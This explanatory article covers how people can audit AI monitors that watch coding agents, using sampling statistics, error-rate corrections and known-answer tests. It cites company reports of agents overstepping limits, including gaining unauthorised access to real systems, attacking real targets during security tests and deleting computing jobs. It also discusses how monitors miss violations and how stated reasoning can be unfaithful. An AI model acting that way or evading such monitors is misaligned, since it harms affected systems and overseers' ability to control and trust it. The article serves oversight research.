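# How people can audit the verdicts of AI monitors whose reasoning they cannot follow

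## AI monitors, their verdicts and what it costs to check them

An AI monitor is an AI system that judges whether another AI system's actions or output are acceptable. Companies use monitors mostly to watch agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by running commands, editing files and operating other software, with little human involvement between steps. Agents produce far more activity than people have time to read, so most of it is checked only by the monitor. The people responsible have to decide how far to rely on the monitor's verdicts, usually without being able to follow its reasoning.

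AI safety researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the wider problem of how people can supervise systems when they lack the time or skill to check all the work themselves. Auditing a monitor is a fairly concrete case of this problem, because each verdict concerns one specific thing, such as a command or a session, and is either right or wrong, or close enough to one of these that counting errors is still useful.

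### From transcript to verdict

A monitor receives a transcript containing the user's request, the agent's messages, its tool calls (the commands it ran, the files it changed) and whatever those tools returned. Some monitors also receive the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a monitor that receives all of this and looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or with company security rules. A monitor then gives a verdict on that one case, either a flag (something is wrong) or a clearance (nothing is wrong). Many monitors add a category, a severity level or a short written explanation.

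Some monitors decide whether to allow an action before it happens. In Auto-review, a feature of OpenAI's coding product Codex, the agent works inside a sandbox that limits which files and networks it can reach. When the agent requests an action outside the sandbox, the request goes to a second agent instead of a person. The second agent approves or refuses the action and gives its rationale. After a refusal, the first agent has to find a safer way to proceed or stop and ask the user.

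Other monitors work offline, on sessions that have already ended. OpenAI's internal monitor gives its verdict within 30 minutes of the end of a session, which is quick for an audit but can be too slow to prevent problems. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* notes that the risk score can arrive after colleagues have already merged the agent's code, so a flag is often a prompt to go back and check that code.

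Companies usually narrow down flagged cases in stages. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a typical process from companies' public documents: a monitor flags cases, filters discard the likely false alarms, another model summarises the rest, and people examine a minority in depth. Most cases that the monitor clears never enter this process. At OpenAI, only interactions that look problematic reach a human, partly to protect employees' privacy.

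### What the deployed systems cover and what people read

By March 2026 OpenAI's internal monitor had run for five months over tens of millions of trajectories (a trajectory is the full record of one agent's run at a task). It covered more than 99.9% of traffic. About 1,000 conversations drew an alert of moderate severity, many of them because OpenAI's staff were deliberately testing the system, and no real conversation drew an alert of the highest severity. That is at most one moderate alert per 10,000 trajectories, so the monitor can't be raising many false alarms at that level. The low alert rate doesn't show how much the monitor misses, since a monitor that cleared everything would raise no alerts at all. Tarre reports that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, which is some evidence that it catches conspicuous cases. OpenAI acknowledged that it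 cannot yet measure the miss rate on open-ended real traffic with confidence.

Auto-review rules only on actions that would leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Under the older arrangement, a person would have received all 720 requests for approval.

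Anthropic has published more about how people review flags. Its *Risk Report: February 2026* describes a monitor for its coding agent, Claude Code. For more than 90% of employees, the monitor checked at least 10% of the agent's code edits and commands. It raised about 10,000 flags a week. A second model removed common kinds of false alarm, and a summarising tool condensed the rest. A researcher then read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts, or one for every 500 flags.

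By April, Anthropic had a larger system with two monitors, described in its risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview. One monitor flagged about 1% of the internal traffic it examined. A filter discarded 95% of those flags, and about 30 summaries a week reached a researcher. Across both monitors, researchers read about 50 trajectories a week. The number was still about 50 in August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is about the company's next report.

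The August figures also show how uneven coverage can be. The monitor that examined prompts and responses together ran on 25% of impactful tool calls from the common coding agents, on 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use, and on about 0.02% of everything else. At the end of that month, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. The sampling rates matter for an audit because an action that no monitor examined has no verdict, but from the outside it looks the same as a cleared action, since neither produces an alert.

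Google DeepMind is at an earlier stage. Its internal prototype had analysed about one million coding-agent tasks by June 2026 and passes suspicious findings to people, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026).

### A worked example

None of these companies can say exactly how many of its monitor's verdicts are wrong, so a hypothetical example with known numbers is useful. Suppose agents take 100,000 actions, of which 100 are real violations. The base rate, the share of actions that are real violations, is then 0.1%. Suppose also that the monitor flags 90% of the violations (its sensitivity, which machine-learning papers usually call recall) and clears 99% of the harmless actions (its specificity).

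| | Flags | Clearances | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real violations | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless actions | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

These values are invented, though two are close to figures companies have published. Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's tests, Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overreached. The example's monitor flags 1.1% of all actions, about the same share as Anthropic's monitor did in April. The base rate is a guess. Because monitors can be evaded, a sensitivity measured on one collection of cases may not hold on another.

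Only 90 of the 1,089 flags from the monitor in the table are correct, about 8%, because the base rate of violations is so low. Harmless actions outnumber violations 999 to 1, so even a 1% error rate on harmless actions produces eleven times as many false flags as true ones. If violations were ten times rarer, the same monitor would produce 9 true flags and roughly 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. Clearances are much more reliable. In the table, only 10 of 98,911 are wrong, about one in 9,900, and those 10 are the violations the monitor missed.

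A company can reduce false alarms by accepting more missed violations. OpenAI, which runs an automatic reviewer on every internal code change, deliberately accepted somewhat lower sensitivity because it believed that people stop using a defence that is slow or noisy. In the example, a stricter threshold for flagging might raise specificity to 99.9% and lower sensitivity to 80%. The monitor would then produce about 180 flags, 44% of them correct, which is a much more manageable workload. But it would miss 20 violations instead of 10, and nobody reading the flags would notice the increase.

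Filters after the monitor have a similar effect. If a filter discarded 95% of the flags in the example, about 54 would remain, so at least 36 of the 90 detected violations would be lost even if it kept no false alarms. (Serious violations are presumably much rarer than one in a thousand in Anthropic's traffic, so the loss there need not be so large.) Anthropic has reported that its first monitor flagged two incidents in which Claude Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but the later stages never brought them to a researcher, probably because those stages concentrated on high-risk scenarios. The sensitivity of the whole pipeline is therefore what matters to an overseer.

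Filling in the table requires ground truth, which is the right answer for each case as established by some method trusted more than the monitor. In live use, overseers don't have those answers. They see only the bottom row, 1,089 flags and 98,911 clearances, and have to learn what they can about the four cells above it.

### Why people cannot follow a verdict

The most obvious obstacle is volume. In 2026 Anthropic investigated incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Its widest search covered about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four incidents that the company already knew of and no others as severe. One person would need about 77 working years to read the 9.2 million at a minute each, so the finding that no others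 were as severe rests on millions of clearances that no team could go through. There was reason for caution because an earlier scan, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set containing the fourth incident, which staff found only while assembling material for METR, an outside evaluator investigating the incidents. Even a single transcript can be too long for a person to check, since the runs in question lasted between 10 and 34 hours each.

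Some verdicts are also hard to check because they require expertise, which extra reading time does little to supply. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose agents sign up new clients. A monitor flags a possible compliance violation, and a human reviewer must work out whether the agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory. Even if the whole file is only two pages long, the reviewer needs to know banking rules and discrimination law, not just how to sort alerts. Trębacz and colleagues saw a similar problem on a smaller scale among Codex users, some of whom approved commands without fully understanding the consequences, because of fatigue, lack of expertise or both.

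A monitor's written explanation may not give the reasons that produced its verdict, even though it is short and in plain language and so seems to solve both problems. Anthropic encountered this with an agent in July 2026, when it said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. Claude had repeatedly written this in its chain of thought. Researchers then edited the evidence the model saw and re-ran one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, from points partway through the transcript. Clearer evidence that the environment was real made the model more willing to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If the stated belief had been driving the behaviour, weakening the belief should have changed the behaviour well before that. Anthropic concluded that it should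 not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

Monitors are language models of the same kind as the agents in those incidents, so their explanations are open to the same doubt. A monitor might clear a command and write that the command touches only test files, when its verdict actually depended on the agent's confident tone. In its April report, Anthropic said that it had analysed some of its monitors' reasoning traces and judged them "reasonably faithful". If that analysis consisted mainly of reading the traces, it is the kind of evidence that proved too weak a few months later. Carlucci and colleagues also warn, according to Help Net Security's summary of their study, that people who review an agent's code tend to go along with the agent's account of its purpose. A monitor's rationale could plausibly influence a reviewer in the same way, and a fluent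 rationale for a wrong verdict would then make the review less reliable than if the monitor had given no rationale.

### What a human check costs

Adding a human reviewer does not guarantee that a monitor's verdicts are checked. A reviewer who dismisses all 1,089 flags in the example is right 92% of the time but stops none of the 90 violations. Dismissing every flag or approving every flag is nominal review, which is human review whose outcome does not depend on whether the verdict is right.

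In practice, human review can drift toward routine approval. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That figure alone is weak evidence of careless review, because most of the prompts are probably harmless and a careful person would approve nearly all of them too. Anthropic gave stronger evidence in its February report, where it said that its employees' review of agents' commands appeared weak, probably because reviewers almost never find anything malicious and stop being cautious. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Reviewers can also misjudge monitors' flags. Anthropic found that staff had dismissed some of its monitors' flags on flawed training environments as false positives, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. So a final human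 ruling can't automatically be treated as ground truth.

Careful review, on the other hand, takes a lot of time. If judging one action from scratch takes ten minutes, the 1,089 flags would take about 180 hours, more than a month's work for one person. Reviewing the 98,911 clearances to find ten mistakes would take about 16,500 hours, or eight working years, and anyone with that much time for review would not have needed the monitor.

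A reviewer doesn't always have to judge a case from scratch, though. If a flag quotes the command that deleted a database, a reviewer can confirm it in a moment. Clearing the same session means claiming that no such command occurs anywhere in it, which a reviewer can't confirm from a single line. How much work a check takes depends on what the verdict asserts and what comes with it. The question for any method of auditing a monitor is what a person can learn about a verdict with less work than judging the case afresh.

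## Random spot-checks of a monitor's verdicts

The simplest way to audit a monitor is to draw some of its verdicts at random and have a person judge those cases from scratch. Each case still takes as much work to judge, but the reviewer needs to judge only a few, because a random sample is also evidence about the verdicts nobody rechecks. The reviewer doesn't have to understand the monitor, and probably shouldn't see its rationale before deciding, since a fluent explanation can sway people.

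Spot-checks answer some questions about a monitor cheaply and others at a prohibitive price, depending mostly on how rare the errors are.

### Finding at least one error

Suppose a share p of the verdicts in some pile is wrong. A verdict drawn at random is right with probability 1 − p, so n independent draws are all right with probability (1 − p)^n. If the auditor wants a probability d of meeting at least one error, the chance of an all-right sample has to fall to 1 − d. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 1 − d and taking logarithms gives the sample size:

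n = ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − p)

| Share of verdicts that are wrong | Rereads for a 50% chance of finding one | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 11 | 17 |
| 5% | 14 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) apply the same calculation to a different kind of audit in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. In these audits, independent experts question AI developers to find out whether they understand the AI-written work they approved. If 25% of contributions would fail, 17 random audits per quarter have a 99% chance of catching at least one failing contribution. They note that at lower failure rates, auditors have to rely on signs of risk to find problems early.

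Random spot-checks find errors far more easily among a monitor's flags than among its clearances. In the running example, 92% of the flags are wrong, so rereading two of them is almost certain to turn up a false alarm. Rereading about 35 gives a 95% chance of finding a real violation and takes an afternoon, or a day at most. Only 10 of the 98,911 clearances are wrong, so by the formula, a 95% chance of finding one of those errors requires about 29,600 rereads.

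This number is slightly too high, because the formula assumes that the auditor might draw the same clearance twice. If the auditor rereads a fraction f of the clearances without repeats, the chance of finding none of the ten missed violations is about (1 − f)^10, which falls to 5% when f is 26%. So the auditor must reread about a quarter of the clearances, or 25,600 of them, to have a 95% chance of finding even one missed violation. At ten minutes each, that takes about two working years.

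A random sample with no errors still lets an auditor put an upper limit on the error rate. If a fraction p of verdicts are wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen verdicts is (1 − p)^n, which drops below 5% once p exceeds roughly 3/n (ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small). So an auditor who rechecks 3,000 randomly chosen clearances and finds no errors can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 clearance in 1,000 is wrong.

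If 1 in 1,000 clearances were wrong, the monitor in the example would have missed 99 violations and flagged 90. The clean sample is therefore compatible with a monitor that misses more than half of all violations. Even with ten misses among the clearances, a random sample of 3,000 has a 73% chance of containing none of them. Researchers at Anthropic were reading about 50 trajectories a week in August. At that rate, they could check 2,600 random clearances in a year, and if all were right, the bound would be about 1 in 870.

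These figures hold only if the reviewer always recognises an error. Veterinary epidemiologists face a similar problem when a country tests a sample of a shipment of live animals, because the test can miss infections. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, lists versions of the calculation that allow for this. In the simplest version, a reviewer who recognises only half of the violations they review finds errors at half the rate, so the sample has to double. In the example, it would then cover just over half of all the clearances.

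Actions are also grouped into sessions, and errors within a session tend to occur together, so a reviewer learns less from twenty actions in one session than from twenty scattered over the whole log. Stevenson gives the standard adjustment, which multiplies the required sample by 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of items read from each group and ρ measures how alike the items in a group are. In his example, a survey of donated cooking stoves visits all 75 households in each sampled village. If ρ is 0.2, it needs 15.8 times as many households as a survey that samples households individually. For twenty actions per session and the same ρ, the multiplier would be 4.8. Reading whole sessions could still take less time overall, but only if knowing the session cuts the time per action to about a fifth.

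### Choosing which verdicts to reread

A single random draw over all actions is usually wasteful. In the example, 1,000 random actions would contain about 11 flags and one real violation, which is too few to say much about either. An auditor does better to sample flags and clearances separately and then combine the results according to the size of each pile:

violations ≈ 1,089 × (share of sampled flags that are real) + 98,911 × (share of sampled clearances that are wrong)

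Statisticians call this stratified sampling. For a fixed number of rereads, the estimate is most precise when each pile's share is proportional to its size multiplied by the spread (the standard deviation) of the right answers within it. In the example, an auditor with 1,000 rereads would check about 232 flags and 768 clearances, even though flags make up only 1.1% of the actions.

The estimate would still be imprecise. The true number of violations is 100, but more than nine times in ten, the 768 sampled clearances would contain no missed violation and the estimate would be about 90. Otherwise, they would usually contain one, which would count as 129 violations (98,911 divided by 768) and raise the estimate to about 219. Stratifying roughly halves the error compared with a simple draw, and almost all of the remaining error comes from the clearances.

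*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it matters how human labels are split among groups of answers. The paper took GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with known answers, and grouped them by the model's stated confidence. With 200 human labels split equally among the groups, the estimate of the model's accuracy had a typical error of 4.6 percentage points. Splitting the labels in proportion to group size reduced the error to 2.5 points, almost as good as the best possible split. The stated confidence was often badly off, but this did not harm the estimate, because confidence was used only to group the answers, and the answers to label were drawn at random within each group. However, GPT-5.5 got about a fifth of the questions wrong. When errors are rare and one small group holds most of the real violations,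 a proportional split would give that group almost no labels.

Many monitors also produce a score, which the auditor can use to reread suspicious clearances more often. Suppose that 1,000 clearances scored just below the threshold for a flag and that 6 of the 10 misses are among them. The auditor could reread all 1,000 and a random 1% of the remaining 97,911, for about 1,980 rereads in total. This would find all six of those misses, whereas a uniform sample of the same size would have an 18% chance of finding any of the 10. To estimate the total number of missed violations, the auditor counts each error found as one divided by its probability of being drawn, so an error among the borderline cases counts as 1 and an error in the 1% sample counts as 100. The auditor has to know these probabilities in advance because they can't be reconstructed from what reviewers happened to look at.

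The 1% sample will probably find nothing, but without it the auditor would learn nothing about violations that the monitor cleared with confidence, which may be the most worrying ones. Choi and colleagues show formally that the labels alone are compatible with any error rate from 0 to 100% among the outputs that nobody examined. A company whose staff read only flagged outputs therefore cannot tell how many of its clearances are wrong. Even with the sample, the bound is weak, since there could still be about 300 misses among the confident clearances if all 979 rereads were clean.

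*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure that keeps adjusting which decisions a person always reviews and which they only spot-check. Each decision has a confidence score. A person reviews every decision that scores below a threshold and spot-checks the rest with a small probability γ. When a spot-check finds an error, the threshold rises sharply, because that error represents about 1/γ similar errors. When a review finds an error below the threshold, the threshold falls slightly. The rises and falls balance when the share of errors that escape review equals a target chosen beforehand. The procedure guarantees this target without assumptions about the data, even when the confidence scores are poor, though people then have to review more decisions.

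In a test of the method on responses to harmful requests, GPT-5.4 voted eight times on whether each response was safe. On SORRY-Bench, a set of 7,040 labelled responses, the share of unsafe responses that escaped review was close to the target. On the smaller StrongREJECT set, it was slightly above the target for two of the three versions of the method.

Between a fifth and a third of the responses in these tests were unsafe, and the guarantee depends on errors being that common. The escaped share can differ from the target by up to 1/γ divided by the total number of errors, plus a term for the step size. If γ is 1% and only ten clearances are wrong, the first term alone is 100/10, or 10, which guarantees nothing because a share cannot exceed 1. Gibbs and colleagues offer a variant for rare errors that controls the escaped errors as a share of all decisions. In the example, that share could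 differ from its target by about 0.1 percentage points, which is ten times the rate of misses the variant would be meant to control.

### Estimating how many violations there are

An overseer who wants to know the number of violations could start from the flags, which cost nothing to count, and correct for false alarms and misses. Rogan and Gladen published such a correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. It requires the monitor's sensitivity and specificity. Every flag is either a detected violation or a false alarm, so, writing θ for the base rate:

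flag rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 / 0.89, or exactly 0.1%. This matches the 100 violations, and nobody has to reread any flags to calculate it.

The correction works this well only because the example gives the exact specificity. If the auditor believed the specificity was 98.95% instead of 99%, the numerator would shrink to 0.00039 and the estimate to 44 violations. At 98.9%, the estimate would be negative. Small errors matter this much because nearly all flags are false alarms, so the correction subtracts one large number from another that is only slightly larger. An error in the sensitivity does much less harm, since believing it to be 80% instead of 90% moves the estimate only from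 100 to 113. To estimate the specificity to within 0.05 percentage points with 95% confidence, the auditor would need about 152,000 correctly labelled harmless cases, which is more than all the actions in the example.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends this correction for LLM judges, which are language models that grade other models' output. A monitor is in effect an LLM judge that grades for violations. The paper adds a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both error rates, so the interval is wide when there are too few labelled cases. In one of the paper's settings, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, about 200 human-labelled cases give an interval narrower than ten percentage points. That is useful for grading answers that are right half the time, but if only 0.1% of cases are violations, the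 interval would be up to a hundred times as wide as the violation rate.

A newer method, prediction-powered inference, does not require estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The auditor has people label a random sample of actions, with 1 for a violation and 0 for a harmless action, and scores the monitor's verdicts the same way. The monitor's average error is the average of verdict minus label across the sample. The auditor subtracts this error from the flag rate over all actions to estimate the violation rate. In a random sample of 10,000 actions from the example, the auditor should find about 100 false alarms and 1 missed violation, for an average error of 0.99%. The flag rate is 1.089%, so the estimated violation rate is 0.099%, or 99 violations in 100,000 actions.

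Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* and proved that prediction-powered inference always has the smaller variance in large samples. It is also unbiased at any sample size if the labelled cases are drawn at random from the cases of interest. A tuned version multiplies the monitor's verdicts by a weight, so it relies less on a monitor that is often wrong. With the best weight and yes-or-no labels, no other method makes better use of the same data.

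The comparison looks different when the alternative is to ignore the monitor. Here are four ways to spend 10,000 human labels on the example, with the standard error of each (roughly, the typical distance between the estimate and the true 100):

| Use of the 10,000 labels | Standard error, in violations |
|---|---|
| Random sample, prediction-powered inference | 95 |
| Random sample, count the violations and ignore the monitor | 30 |
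| Random sample, tuned prediction-powered inference | 29 |
| All 1,089 flags and 8,911 random clearances | 10 |

Plain prediction-powered inference does three times worse than counting, because it adds noise from a thousand false alarms. The tuned version fixes this but is barely better than counting. The monitor becomes much more useful only when people use its verdicts to choose which actions to read, which makes the estimate from the same 10,000 labels about three times as precise.

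Real judges show a similar pattern even when the outcome of interest is common. Choi and colleagues had eight models grade one another's answers, which gave 56 pairings, and tested whether calibrating the judge would take fewer human labels than labelling the answers directly. Calibration would take fewer labels in 6 pairings on MMLU-Pro and in none on a benchmark that includes images. Claude Sonnet 5 graded GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, yet calibrating it would have taken four times as many labels as labelling the answers directly. A judge can reach high accuracy by accepting most answers from a model that is usually right, but such a judge is poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. By the same formula, calibrating the monitor in the example would take more than twelve times as many labels as a direct count.

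Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, found at most small gains in precision from prediction-assisted estimation. They compared 33 configurations of LLM judges with people who had experience in the relevant jobs, all rating AI responses to workplace tasks. The people found 61.1% of the responses acceptable, while the judges' figures ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. All the judges did better than chance at identifying which of two responses people had rated higher, but their median score was only 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. An uncorrected count of a judge's verdicts can therefore be almost arbitrary, even when the judge ranks responses better than chance.

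### Error rates measured on one agent and used on another

Companies would like to measure a monitor's error rates once and keep using them. Lee and colleagues prefer the older correction partly because it stays unbiased when the labelled sample and the live traffic differ in their mix, whereas existing alternatives can become biased. The correction works when violations are more common in one set than in the other, but only if the monitor's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both, and they may well not be. Some transcripts are harder to judge than others, so two agents that produce different kinds of transcript will get different error rates from the same monitor, even if the monitor isn't told which agent it is examining.

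Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, worked out how wrong the corrected figure will be. If s and t are the sensitivity and specificity, the estimate for a new agent is off by

[θ (s_new − s_old) + (1 − θ) (t_old − t_new)] / (s_old + t_old − 1)

Suppose the monitor in the example keeps its specificity of 99% on a new agent, but its sensitivity falls from 90% to 45% because the new agent's sessions are longer. If the agent commits 100 violations in 100,000 actions, the corrected estimate, which still assumes 90% sensitivity, is 49. For another agent that commits 80 violations in as many actions, and on which the monitor's sensitivity is still 90%, the estimate is 80. The first agent appears to commit fewer violations than the second only because the monitor misses more of them.

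A drop of this size is realistic. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-browsing runs by AI agents with expert labels and verdicts from several LLM judges. For three judges, sensitivity (the share of successful runs that the judge recognised as successful) was between 0.84 and 0.88 on the shortest third of the runs and between 0.18 and 0.48 on the longest third. Corrections calibrated on the other agents gave estimates of an agent's success rate that ranged from 9.7 percentage points too high to 18.6 points too low. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun the analysis, and they note that length may not be the cause, since long runs could differ from short ones in other ways. The judges were also assessing task success, so the performance of a monitor that looks for violations might degrade more or less.

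The main experiment uses partly simulated data and four agents whose true success rates are known. Even with the judge's exact average error rates on the calibration cases, the correction was biased by 24.5 percentage points for the worst-affected agent. Its nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true success rate 1.6% of the time, and it never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 repetitions.

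They recommend instead that people label a random sample of each new agent's own runs. A statistical model first predicts the right answer for every run from the judge's verdict and features such as length. The auditor then sends each run to a human with a known probability. For each labelled run, the auditor subtracts the prediction from the human label, divides the difference by that probability and adds the result to the prediction. Unlabelled runs keep their original predictions, and the estimate is the average over all runs. Errors in the predictions cancel out on average, however bad the model is, because the auditor controls the sampling and knows the probabilities. This method is prediction-powered inference extended to unequal sampling rates. On the four-agent benchmark, the bias stayed below 0.003, and the intervals contained the true value about 94 to 95% of the time.

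A more obvious repair would be to measure the error rates separately for each kind of run. Ameur and colleagues tried this in a second simulation with 48 combinations of length, type of task and number of tool calls. With 600 labelled runs, the combinations that had enough labels covered only 21% of the new agent's runs, and the typical error was 0.188. With 4,800 labels, the error was still 0.077. A random audit of 12% of the new agent's runs reduced it to about 0.02. Calling the same judge several times and taking a majority vote doesn't reliably help either, because it makes the judge more consistent on each run, including the runs it usually gets wrong. Ameur and colleagues also examined inference from three judges without human labels, but suggest it only as a secondary analysis when there is a budget for human labels.

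The case for random audits over borrowed error rates seems strong to methodologists of quite different kinds, and it depends more on how the sample is drawn than on any one simulation. But auditing 12 percent of the running example means checking 12,000 actions, which is a year's work for one person. An error of 0.02 is also twenty times the base rate of violations, so an unbiased estimate from a random audit can still be far too noisy to count rare events.

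### Checking the results as they come in

Auditors rarely wait until the end to look at their results, and instead check each week and stop when the answer seems clear. This undermines ordinary confidence intervals, which are valid only for one look at a time fixed in advance. Ameur and colleagues simulated an auditor who recomputed a 95% interval after every run, up to 3,000 runs. The intervals contained the true rate at every look in only 53.5% of the trials. Confidence sequences, which use wider intervals designed for continuous checking, did so in 99.5%.

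The auditor in effect bets against each candidate error rate, keeping a running score that starts at 1 and grows when the data don't fit that rate. If the rate is the true one, its score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the auditor checks. The auditor can therefore rule out any rate once its score reaches 20. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) applies similar guarantees to an auditor who searches for failures and chooses each new case based on earlier ones.

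These methods let auditors look at the results early, but they don't allow for changes to the system being audited. The confidence sequence assumes that the agent stays the same and that its tasks are drawn independently. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026), which covers spot-checks of automated fraud decisions, handles change by having the auditor set a limit beforehand on how far error rates may drift within the period. The auditor cannot confirm from the audit data that this limit is right. A year of 50 spot-checks a week would probably mix verdicts from several versions of both the agent and the monitor, so the bound of 1 in 870 would describe an average over systems that the company may no longer be running.

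### What election audits can take for granted

The best-known spot-checks with a formal guarantee are the risk-limiting audits that some US states use for elections. Machines count paper ballots and report a winner. Officials then draw ballots at random for people to read, and continue until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough. If it never is, all the ballots are counted by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will let a wrong result stand. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) cites a 2019 pilot in Rhode Island and a 2024 statewide audit in Georgia.

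One version uses the same kind of running score. Suppose a machine reports that a candidate won a two-way race with 55% of the vote. The score starts at 1. Each sampled ballot for the winner multiplies it by 1.1, and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.9. With a risk limit of 5%, officials can stop when the score reaches 20. If the report is right, this takes about 600 ballots on average, and the number hardly depends on how many people voted. If the reported share is 50.5%, it takes about 60,000. Close races and rare misses both need large samples because the sample has to distinguish between two possibilities that differ in very few items.

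All of this depends on a person being able to read a sampled ballot correctly. The voter marked or checked the paper, so it records the vote independently of the machine's count, and reading it takes seconds and no expertise. Officials also have to store the ballots securely. If the storage was flawed, the usual audit can't recover the right result, and researchers recommend a new vote.

A spot-check on a monitor needs a complete log and a reviewer who gets the answer right. The log has to include actions that no monitor examined, and neither the agent nor the monitor should be able to alter it. Finding such a reviewer is harder. Gibbs and colleagues assume that the auditor is always correct, and Ameur and colleagues treat expert labels as the truth.

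A reviewer would have to be very accurate to measure rare errors. Suppose a reviewer mistakes 1 in 1,000 harmless actions for violations. In a sample of 10,000 clearances from the example, they would report about 11 missed violations, of which 1 is real, and scaling up would give an estimate of about 109 misses instead of 10. A second reviewer could quickly recheck those 11 cases, but would not see the violations that the first reviewer overlooked, which would make the monitor appear better than it is. Where the right answer depends on expertise that the reviewer lacks, or nobody can establish it, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of how often the reviewer and the monitor disagree.

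## Testing a monitor on cases with known answers

Random sampling measures a monitor's misses poorly because real violations are rare. In the running example, an auditor would have to judge about 100,000 actions to find 100 violations. A known-answer test avoids this by using cases that people have already judged correctly. The auditor gives these cases to the monitor and counts its correct verdicts, without needing to understand how it reached them. If the monitor flags about 90% of 100 known violations, the estimate of its sensitivity is accurate to within about six percentage points. That estimate holds only for violations like the ones in the test, and finding test cases that resemble live work is much harder than counting correct verdicts.

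### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

The test needs known harmless cases as well as known violations, since a monitor that flagged everything would have perfect sensitivity. The auditor mixes the two and gives them to the monitor without the answers. Many monitors give each case a score, such as 0 to 10, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. To measure sensitivity at a 5% false-alarm rate (a specificity of 95%), the auditor sets the threshold so that 5% of the harmless cases score above it, then calculates the share of violations that score above it.

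Repeating this at every threshold gives a curve of sensitivity against false-alarm rate. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An overseer usually learns more from the sensitivity at a false-alarm rate the staff can handle, because most of the area comes from rates too high for any company to accept.

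The false-alarm rate that staff can handle may be too low to measure. With 1,000 harmless test cases, a 5% rate produces about 50 false alarms, but a 0.1% rate produces about one, which is too few to estimate the rate reliably. Wrong labels also make low rates hard to measure. If 1% of the cases labeled harmless are really violations, a perfect monitor will appear to have a false-alarm rate of 1%.

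### Where the known answers come from

The most realistic test cases are records of real work that people have labelled. Software provides many of them, because a bug that a developer later fixed is a known error in the change that introduced it. *CR-Bench* (2026) used known defects to test AI code reviewers, which caught a far larger share of the high-severity defects than of the low-severity ones. They also struggled with some defects that a reviewer could recognise only by knowing the wider system. A single sensitivity figure can therefore hide large differences between kinds of error.

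Individual misses can also be informative. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), every model accepted a bug in Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, because a code comment and the author's description both said that the code worked as intended. The models spent 8% of their effort running code and most of the rest reading and searching it. A monitor that reads an agent's account of its own work could make the same mistake.

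Records of serious violations are scarce, and they include only what somebody noticed. Researchers therefore construct violations, usually by telling an agent to misbehave and then removing the instruction from the transcript. This gives them as many cases as they want, including kinds that nobody has yet seen in live use. But an agent told to misbehave may do so differently from one that misbehaves unprompted.

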